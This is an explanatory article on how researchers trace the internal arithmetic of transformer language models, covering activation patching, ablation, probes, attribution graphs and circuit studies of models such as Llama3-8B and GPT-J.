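# How language models solve arithmetic and math word problems: tracing the internal calculation

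## Language models, sums and circuits: the background

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. By picking a likely piece, appending it and predicting again, it can write whole pages. Many models can also do arithmetic. Given "226 - 68 =" they produce 158, and given a short story about shopping or baking they can often produce the right total, although no programmer wrote them a rule for subtraction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out how models do this by studying the computations inside a network as well as the text it produces.

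### From prompt to answer in one pass

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses "226 - 68 =" as its running example and studies Meta's Llama3-8B most closely. This model has 32 layers and about eight billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour.

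The text first becomes a row of tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. In Llama 3 every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so the prompt has four of them: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. Each token then receives a vector, a long list of numbers, from a lookup table. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each position the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds something back, first through its attention heads and then through a feed-forward block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP:

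h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors entering the layer and h″ for those leaving it. Since layers only add, the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs added. (A rescaling step complicates this a little, and most accounts leave it out.) A researcher can therefore split the final vector into these parts and work out how much each component contributed. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare the stream to the table in a jury room where a new panel arrives every morning, reads some of the notes left by earlier panels, and leaves its own.

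Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. At the equals sign, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector at each of the four positions. The softmax function turns the four matching scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds it to the stream at the equals sign. If nearly all the weight falls on 68, the head has in effect copied information about 68 to the end of the prompt. A head can only use information from its current position and earlier ones, so the position of 226 never receives anything about 68. The equals sign comes last, so it can receive information from the whole problem. It is also the answer position, the last token before the result, where the model must produce 158.

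An MLP works at one position at a time. Its basic form is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

and it is easiest to read neuron by neuron. Each row of the matrix W₁ describes a pattern. The function σ lets a neuron respond strongly when the vector matches its pattern and little or not at all otherwise, and each column of W₂ is a fixed vector that the neuron writes into the stream in proportion to its response. (The b terms are constant offsets; Llama 3 uses a somewhat more elaborate version of the first step.) Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The prompt "226 - 68 =" sets it off, and the vector it writes slightly favours the number tokens in that range.

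After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the equals sign into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable, so many small contributions in favour of 158 can add up to near certainty. The whole computation, from tokens through all the layers to one set of probabilities, is called a forward pass.

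### Where the procedure comes from

People choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the size of the vectors and the formulas above, and training sets the weights. Training starts from random weights and runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each token, it measures how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. A worksheet containing "226 - 68 = 158" is processed the same way as a line from a novel. If weights that subtract correctly also lower the prediction error, training can arrive at them, but it doesn't label the result as subtraction or produce a description of how it works.

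Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the same point about the company's model, Claude, which had no built-in mathematical algorithm and had to learn addition from text. For this reason, Nikankin and colleagues studied models with no extra training on arithmetic, to see what models learn from ordinary text prediction.

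### Word problems and GSM8K

Unlike a bare sum, a word problem doesn't state which operation to use. The standard collection of word problems is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It has about 8,500 grade-school problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Hired writers wrote the problems, with instructions not to reuse templates, and explained each solution in ordinary sentences. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

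*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a short math word problem. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. The solution has two steps, 48 ÷ 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72.

Solving a word problem requires an operation plan (for example, halve a number, then add the result to the original) and correct arithmetic, and a model can fail at either. One of Cobbe and colleagues' sample outputs fails only in the plan. A kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms, and the question is how much food they need in a week. The right answer is 147 kilograms. A model with six billion weights wrote 5 × 7 = 35, then 2 × 7 = 14, then 35 + 14 = 49. The arithmetic is correct, but the first calculation leaves out the number of shepherds and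 the second leaves out how much each bulldog eats.

### Answering at once, in writing, or with a calculator

A correct answer on the screen can come about in three ways, and claims about "how models do arithmetic" often run them together.

In the simplest case, the answer is the next token. Given "226 - 68 =", the model outputs 158 after one forward pass, so any subtraction happened inside its 32 layers.

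Alternatively, the model can write out intermediate steps before its final answer, which is called a chain of thought. For Natalia's clips, it might first write that she sold 24 in May, and only then give the total. The architecture suggests why this should help. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, an attention head in layer 3 can draw on earlier positions only as they stood at layer 3. The early layers at later positions therefore cannot use a result that was first computed in layer 25. Once the model has written "24" as a token, the number enters again at the first layer, and all the layers are available for the next step.

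In the remaining case, another program does the arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues' models often got arithmetic wrong, so they added a calculator and trained the models to mark calculations in a special format. Whenever a model wrote an expression such as 48/2 in that format, a few lines of Python calculated the result and overwrote the model's own answer tokens. Today's assistants that write and run code do the same on a larger scale. A right answer obtained this way shows that the model set up the calculation properly, but gives no evidence about how the network itself does arithmetic.

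Writing out the steps can make a large difference. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-weight model to give the final answer directly, and its score on GSM8K fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. The drop probably reflects the loss of both the steps and the calculator, since a model that writes no steps has no chance to use the calculator.

Circuit studies mostly cover a single forward pass. Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts whose result is one token, and gave no worked examples, to avoid picking up anything unrelated to the calculation. The mechanisms found in such studies may well also operate within each line of a chain of thought, where the model still has to get from "48 / 2 =" to "24", but that needs separate evidence.

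### Why researchers study small sums

Sums of this size are too easy to test the best current systems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that measures AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems. The best solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

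The detailed work still concerns small models, partly because outsiders have limited access to the strongest ones. Most methods for tracing a calculation require reading the model's internal values and overwriting some of them, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published the weights. The weights of the strongest models are unpublished. The one open-weight system in First Proof's test solved none of the ten problems.

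Small numbers also make the calculation easier to locate. If the answer is a single token, the model must have all of it ready at one position by the end of one forward pass. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) stops at 520 because both of the models it studies, GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX-20B, have a separate token for every whole number up to that point.

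A sum has one right answer, which a script can compute for thousands of prompts that differ in a single operand or sign. Word problems are less clear-cut. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 GSM8K test problems and found 11 with a wrong official answer and 9 with an ambiguous question. It is one of several projects that had to clean the data before using it.

The labour involved also limits this research. Anthropic, which has access to the internals of its own closed models, reported in 2025 that a person needed some hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, and that even then its method captured only a fraction of the computation. Findings about Llama3-8B or GPT-NeoX-20B describe how those models handle short problems. They don't show the limits of what a larger model can do, and a larger model may do the same sum differently.

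### Circuits and three explanations

Researchers can map a model's whole computation by drawing every attention head and MLP as a point, with an arrow wherever the output of one feeds into another. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of this map whose components jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues also require the set of components to be minimal and to carry out the computations that the task needs. Under this stricter definition, a subtraction circuit is a small group of heads and MLPs that still favours the correct answer after researchers replace the activity of everything else with an uninformative average. The points can also be smaller than whole MLPs, down to single neurons. Some researchers look for one circuit that serves a whole class of prompts, while others map the influences behind the answer to a single prompt.

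Knowing which components matter does not settle what they compute, and there are three main candidates.

The model may have stored the answers. Training text contains many sums, and 158 could be what followed "226 - 68 =" there. With operands from 0 to 999 and no negative results, there are only 500,500 possible subtractions, so a model with eight billion weights might be able to store them all. Two ten-digit numbers can form close to 10²⁰ pairs, which is far too many to store. The worry is more concrete for word problems, because GSM8K has been on the internet since 2021. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination test to four open models of roughly two to four billion weights and flagged between 21 and 78 percent of the GSM8K samples, depending on the model. The test flagged none of the samples in a version that kept the wording and numbers but redefined the operations,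 and so could not have been in the training data. This is good evidence that some of the GSM8K text leaked into training, but it does not show that the models answer by recalling it.

Or the model may have learned a general algorithm, such as the longhand subtraction that children learn. For 226 − 68, this means borrowing to get 16 − 8 = 8, borrowing again to get 11 − 6 = 5, and bringing down the remaining 1. The same steps work for every pair of numbers, including pairs that never occurred in training, and for numbers of any length if there is enough room.

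The last candidate is a collection of partial rules, none of which can subtract on its own. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is a real example of such a rule. Suppose another rule favours numbers ending in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule favouring results below 165 would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". Unlike a table of stored answers, it can cover sums that were not in the model's training data, but it may fail where too few rules apply. Queloz and Beckmann see this as normal for language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, none of which determines the result alone.

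All three methods would print 158, so a high score on familiar sums doesn't show which one a model uses. Their internal traces should differ. A component that responds to one exact pair of operands suggests storage, one that tracks whether a borrow has occurred suggests longhand, and many neurons that each respond to a broad range suggest partial rules. A model may also combine these methods. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues could read off the right answer from about layer 26 of 44 when all the numbers were below 100, but only from layers 35 to 40 when they were larger. They suspect that the model uses different mechanisms for easy and hard sums.

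## How researchers trace a calculation inside a model

To find out whether a model uses stored answers, a longhand algorithm or a collection of partial rules, researchers have to examine the values inside the network while it processes a sum. A number can be present in the residual stream without affecting the answer, so most studies also change something inside the model and check whether the output changes.

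### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. Nikankin and colleagues used it to find the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the output of every MLP and attention head at each of the four token positions. They then ran it on another prompt, such as "226 - 68 =", and replaced the output of a single component at one position, such as the layer 20 MLP at the equals sign, with the saved output. The later layers then computed as usual from the changed values. They repeated this for each component and position, using 100 prompts for each of the four operations, and averaged the results.

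If a component carries something that matters to the result, the swap should make 158 less probable and 38, the answer to the other sum, more probable. The effect score averages the two relative changes:

E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before the swap, and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose the swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The first term is then 2 and the second is 0.5, so E is 1.25. A swap that changes neither probability gives an E of 0.

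In this example a rise of 0.002 counts four times as much as a fall of 0.3, so the result depends heavily on the measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, because most patching effects add up in the logits and probabilities distort them. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and three successive swaps each cut the right answer's logit lead by 2, from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0. Its probability goes from 0.998 to 0.98, then 0.88, then 0.5. Judged by probability, the last swap looks far more important than the first, although all three cut the logit lead equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared measures and ways of corrupting the prompt in models of up to six billion weights, and found that these choices could lead to different conclusions about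 the same model.

Nikankin and colleagues' version disrupts a working calculation to test whether a component's normal output is necessary. To test whether a value is sufficient, a researcher can save it from the run on "226 - 68 =", insert it into the run on "21 + 17 =", and check whether 158 appears. The two tests can disagree. If two heads both copy 68 to the equals sign, disrupting one of them may do no harm, although inserting the saved output of either might be enough. If the answer needs one head for 226 and another for 68, disrupting either does harm, but inserting the output of only one achieves little.

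The second prompt also determines what researchers can conclude from a result. If the first prompt is "226 - 68 =" and the second is "21 + 17 =", both operands and the operation differ, so a large effect shows only that the component carries some information about the problem. If the second prompt is "226 - 61 =", only the second operand differs, so a head that copies only 226 should have no effect.

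### Ablation and circuit faithfulness

Ablation switches a component off instead of giving it another prompt's value. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers this option when no contrasting prompt is available. It warns that zeros can put a network in a state it doesn't reach in normal use, so a wrong answer may result from that unusual state and reveal little about what the component does.

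Nikankin and colleagues instead replaced a component's output with its average over all their arithmetic prompts. The average keeps what the sums have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next, and removes what is particular to 226 and 68. To score a circuit c, they averaged out everything outside it and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. Their measure, NL, is the logit of the correct token divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the correct answer is in the lead. Circuit faithfulness is then

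F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL(M) is the score of the intact model, which is always 1 here because the researchers kept only sums the model got right. NL(∅) is the score with every component averaged out. Suppose that in that state the logit of 158 is 12 and the leading token's is 20, which gives a score of 12/20 = 0.6. With the circuit's components restored, the logit of 158 rises to 19 and the leading token's stays at 20, which gives 0.95. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.95 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.875.

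The circuit in this example recovers 87.5 percent of what was lost, but another token still scores higher than the correct one, so the model would print the wrong number. Circuit faithfulness is therefore not the same as accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit averaged 0.96 for faithfulness across the four operations. This is strong evidence that they had found most of the components involved, but it doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96 percent of problems right. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found faithfulness scores highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

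### Linear probes and the logit lens

To find out where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes. For each layer and position, they recorded the vector h on many correctly answered sums and trained a simple classifier,

p = softmax(Wh + b)

to name the answer from h alone. W has one row for each of 1,000 possible answers. Training adjusts only W and b, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. On sums that the probes had not seen, they could name the answer reliably only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Since their circuit contained only MLPs in those layers, the researchers inferred that these MLPs write the answer into the stream.

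The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a blogger known as nostalgebraist, needs no training. It applies the model's own final matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. If 158 ranks first after layer 24, the vector at that layer already contains the answer in the form the model uses for its output. If 158 does not appear, the result is harder to interpret, because an early layer may hold the answer in a form that the final matrix cannot decode. Nikankin and colleagues also applied the lens to the fixed output vectors of single neurons, to see which number tokens each neuron makes more likely.

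### When the model doesn't use what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that a value is available at some position. The rest of the network may still ignore it, and Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a case where it does. They trained small 10-layer transformers from scratch on a single task. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network had to produce that digit of N written in base B:

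y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the division gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder is 15. Three separately trained networks averaged 99.83 percent correct on combinations of N and B that were not in their training data.

The natural order for evaluating the formula is to compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder. At the position of the digit D, a linear probe recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly (an R² of 1.00, where R² is the share of variation explained) and the quotient N/Bᴰ nearly as well (0.96). A linear formula given only the raw values of N, B and D reached 0.25 for Bᴰ and 0.50 for the quotient. These results suggest but do not prove that the network does the division at this position and passes the quotient on to the positions that produce the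 answer.

Darade and Thorat tested this by patching only what the answer positions read from the position of D, using values from a donor prompt that differed in one input. If this route carried the quotient, a donor with N = 100 instead of 255, which has a quotient of 6.25, should move the answer from 15 towards 6. But donors with a different N or B changed none of the answers. When the donor had a different D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The route carried the information about which digit to produce, and the quotient that the probe had found at the same position had no effect through it.

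Darade and Thorat also probed the networks before training, when their weights were random, and could already read many of the same values, in some cases almost as well as after training. The architecture mixes the inputs in ways that can make these values readable even if the network has learned nothing. In a further search, they found that N, B and D reach the answer positions along mostly separate routes. How those positions combine them is unknown, and the networks may still compute something like the formula there, so Darade and Thorat claim only that the quotient doesn't travel along the route they tested. Their networks are tiny and learned only one task, and probes of Llama3-8B may not mislead in the same way. Still, a probe result alone is weak evidence that a value is a step in the calculation.

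### Patching part of a vector

Patching a whole vector can change several quantities at once, because the stream at one position can hold more than one. Researchers can use distributed alignment search to look for the part of the vector that holds one chosen quantity. Ameisen and colleagues list it among the most common techniques for refining hypotheses.

The researcher starts from a hypothesis, for instance that a model given "2 + 3 + 4 =" first computes 2 + 3 and stores the 5. In a second prompt, "5 + 1 + 7 =", the first two numbers add up to 6. If the stored 5 became a 6 and nothing else changed, the model should answer 6 + 4 = 10, which is the right answer to neither prompt. The search then takes the vector h at some layer and position and replaces only the part that lies in a small subspace:

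h_new = h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

Here h′ is the vector from the second prompt, and the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts Q over many pairs of prompts until the output matches the predicted answer as often as possible. The researcher then tests the subspace on new pairs.

Success on new pairs is better evidence than a probe provides, because the later layers must have used what was swapped. But the method only tests the hypothesis it starts with, so it can't reveal a procedure that nobody thought of. A flexible search may also find directions that produce the predicted answer even though the model doesn't normally use them.

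### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs map the influences behind a model's output on one prompt, and researchers can build one without a starting hypothesis. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

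The work begins with a replacement for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues considered single neurons poor units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using "features", artificial neurons of which only a few are active at a time. A feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

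aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = the sum, over all layers k up to l, of W_dec(k→l) aᵏ

Here xˡ is the stream at layer l, aˡ lists the feature activations, and ŷˡ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both the difference between ŷˡ and the real output and the amount of feature activity. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Researchers label a feature, such as one for Dallas or Texas, by looking at the texts that activate it.

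The imitation is imperfect. In an 18-layer research model, replacing all the MLPs with features gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which hold the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitated ones. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives each position) and the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the copy's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features work the way the original MLPs do.

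With these parts frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence = activation of the source × weight of the connection

If a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has a weight of 0.5, the Dallas feature adds 2 to the Texas feature's input. The Texas feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions, including those from error nodes.

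Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers drop the signs of the influences, rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. A² then holds the influence along routes of two steps, A³ along routes of three, and

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence along routes of every length. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold. They then group features with similar roles by hand, for example all the Texas features. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, one path runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut runs from Dallas directly to Austin.

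The graph describes only the copy, so the last step is to check it by intervening in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened, while the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, its output changed to "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless the state is a real intermediate step. The same procedure produced the graph for 36 + 59, which is discussed below with the parallel rules.

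Some of these checks are easier to pass than they seem. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature will almost certainly weaken the features directly connected to it, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Effects at least two steps away, and especially effects on the final output, are better tests. Ameisen and colleagues also usually reported the choice of layer that gave the largest effect. In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time and compared the results with the graphs' estimates. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Another test compared disturbances in the copy and in the original, which matched reasonably well after one layer but much less well after many layers.

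### Where attribution graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Error nodes sometimes prevent a full trace. When Haiku refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

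Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended to a particular position, only that information moved from there to another position. For example, Haiku answers B when asked which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph shows that the "B" came from the B in the list, but omits the key step of how the model picked out 1945. This omission may matter little in a sum of two numbers, but it probably matters more in word problems, where choosing the right numbers can be the hard part.

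Anthropic has since filled some of this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split a head's query and key vectors into features and list the pairs that raised its score for a position. For the World War II question, they found that the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. The method doesn't automatically show why other positions received less attention, and it gives up the exact linearity of the earlier graphs. A 2026 conference paper, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still starts from the premise that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

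The AI company Goodfire tried the original method on a mechanism that researchers already knew. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a set of the model's neurons lowers the scores of numbers below the starting year and raises the scores of those above it. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained its own features for the model and built a graph for this one prompt.

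The most influential features did favour larger numbers, and researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. The details matched that study less well. One of the strongest features mainly favoured numbers above 60 whatever the starting year was, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. A third favoured even numbers after odd years, which the original study had not reported. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may have let in distractors. The method still found relevant parts of the model, but it showed less clearly than the neuron analysis how those parts make the comparison.

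A joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes a similar problem with addition. Other methods suggest that some models represent numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of inputs. Training the features preserves information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth structure into pieces. The review compares a graph to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y.

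### How the prompts shape the circuit

Averaging over many prompts avoids that problem but can hide differences between prompts. A typical circuit search scores how much each connection matters on each prompt, averages the scores, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. It returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from the rest.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing addition problems with the unrelated task of recalling which object is in which box. Their faithfulness score has the same form as the one above but uses the logit gap between the right answer and a wrong one.

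| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. The circuit from the mixture does well on both, and 98 percent of its connections also occur in at least one of the other two. It is largely two mechanisms joined together, but researchers could not tell this from its high scores alone.

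The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the wording or the number of items, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Across three models, circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Addition did better than most, with three pairs working both ways and two working one way, but this is a small sample from one model. In one case, a circuit for sums with three operands also worked on sums with two, but a circuit for two operands did not work on sums with three. The researchers propose grouping prompts by which connections in the model matter before searching for circuits. Their automatic method separated the clearest cases, but it was not consistently better than random grouping on subtler ones.

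The 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues report likewise applies to the kind of prompt they searched on, which was sums with two operands written in digits. Finding out whether the same components handle three operands, or a sum stated in words, requires a separate experiment.

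## How the numbers reach the point where the answer is computed

Studies of several open models, most with 3 to 20 billion weights, find that the models solve short arithmetic problems in similar stages. In "226 - 68 =", the early layers process 226, the minus sign and 68 separately, each at its own position. Around the middle of the network, a few attention heads copy information about them to the equals sign, where the middle and late MLPs produce the answer. The studies differ on where each stage begins and ends, partly because they use different models and partly because probes and interventions can place the same stage at different layers.

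In Llama3-8B, the first MLP acts before any important head moves information between the operands and the operator, so it responds to each token on its own. Nikankin and colleagues found that one of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. The arithmetic circuit worked well with only 1 percent of this layer's neurons. The researchers suggest that the layer adds numerical detail to each token that later neurons can use.

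### The first trace, in GPT-J

This account goes back to Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and 28 layers, and used causal mediation analysis. Here, that meant patching activations between two questions that differed only in their operands, one attention block or MLP at a time. They tested four operations in six wordings, with 50 pairs of questions for each combination and numbers up to 300.

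Three kinds of component had large effects: the first MLP at the operands, and the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. Changing the operator while keeping the operands gave a similar pattern.

A large effect could mean that a component carries the operands or that it carries the result. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If an MLP's output contains only the result, swapping it between these two questions should change nothing, because both results are 32. If it contains the operands, the swap should still matter. They summarised the outcome as the share of the total MLP effect that comes from the last token in the second half of the network:

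RI = Σ(late MLPs at the last token) log(IE + 1) / Σ(all MLPs) log(IE + 1)

In GPT-J, the late MLPs accounted for 40.2 percent of the total effect of patching individual MLPs when the two prompts had different results, but only 4.4 percent when the results were equal. In Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat (a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic), this share fell from 33–43 percent to 5–8 percent. The attention layers with the largest effects were much the same in both conditions, with a peak at layer 13. This is good evidence that attention carries the operands and the late MLPs add information about the result.

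To test whether the late MLPs matter whenever GPT-J has to output a number, even without calculating, Stolfo and colleagues also asked it questions that state two quantities and ask for one of them. The late MLPs' share was 8.7 percent on these questions and 4.2 percent on factual questions, such as which country a city is the capital of.

### The heads that carry the operands

Stolfo and colleagues patched whole attention blocks, so they could not tell which heads copied the numbers. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tested heads one at a time in LLaMA2-7B. Fewer than 5 percent of the heads mattered much, and these were mainly in layers 12 to 17. The MLPs had almost no effect until about layer 17. Switching off the important heads cut accuracy by around 70 percent, while switching off random heads changed it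 by less than 2 percent.

Some of these heads attend mostly to the operands and others to the operator. The claim that particular heads fetch operands is based on these attention patterns. The patching does not show what information the heads carry, because the comparison prompts replaced the operation with an irrelevant word, as in "42 nothing 34 is equal to".

Nikankin and colleagues tested this more directly in Llama3-8B. Three heads matter for all four operations: head 2 in layer 2 attends to the operator, head 13 in layer 15 to the second operand, and head 21 in layer 16 to the first. They blocked attention into the position of 68 in all earlier layers to find out whether head 13 copies only 68 or also something already computed from 226. The circuit performed as well as before, so the head needs only information about 68 itself. The test gave the same result for the other two heads.

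Six attention heads were enough to reach a circuit faithfulness of 0.96 to 0.98 for addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads, spread from layer 2 to layer 22, and still reached only 0.90.

A head that always attends to the same operand may also be made up of smaller units that handle different numbers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) split the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into such units and found that each fetches only operands that fit a simple numerical pattern.

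### A two-layer window in Llama3-8B

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this copying Llama3-8B needs. They worked mostly with sums of three numbers, such as "42 + 20 + 15 =", and removed connections until the model failed.

They first tested how long each position could go without information about the numbers elsewhere. For each token, they replaced the vector after the first L layers with its average over prompts that had the same token in that place and random numbers in the others:

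x̃ₜ = E[ xₜ after L layers, over prompts x′ with x′ₜ = xₜ ]

At the position of 20, this average still reflects the number 20 and its place in an addition of three numbers, but not 42 or 15. At the equals sign, it reflects none of the three numbers. The model still answered nearly all the sums correctly when the averages replaced layers 0 to 14, but its accuracy collapsed when they also replaced layer 15.

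From layer 15 onwards, the researchers then stopped every position except the last from attending to any other, which did not hurt performance. (They always allowed attention to the marker that begins the text, because the model stops working properly without it.) Finally, they let the last position attend to the others in fewer and fewer layers, and layers 15 and 16 were enough. The reduced model correctly answered 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model got right. Mamidanna and colleagues call this percentage faithfulness too, but it measures accuracy, unlike the logit-based score described earlier.

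A reduced model can succeed by a route the full model does not normally use, so the researchers also cut the last position's attention to earlier tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply on every task when they cut it in layer 15, and on all but two tasks when they cut it in layer 16. Of the 64 heads in these two layers, five were enough to keep accuracy at 95.5 percent. Three of the five attend to the first, second and third operands respectively, and the heads for the first two operands are the same ones Nikankin and colleagues had found by patching.

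In the reduced model, the position of 20 never receives the 42, and the sums still come out right. The model therefore doesn't need to add 42 and 20 at that position, store 62 there and add 15 later.

The experiment does not show in which layer information about the operator reaches the equals sign. The prompts in each average all had the same operators, so information about the plus signs could have reached the equals sign in an early layer without affecting the result. A head that copies the operator in layer 2 is therefore consistent with the operands arriving within a two-layer window.

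The window also works less well for some tasks. The reduced model kept 98.7 percent of the full model's correct answers on two-number subtraction, 85.4 percent on addition and 71.0 percent on multiplication, which fits with Nikankin and colleagues needing more heads for multiplication. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the window had to start at layer 9 and span seven or eight layers, and even then the reduced models kept only 44 to 79 percent. The reduced Llama3-8B failed almost completely on word problems, so their operands must need additional processing.

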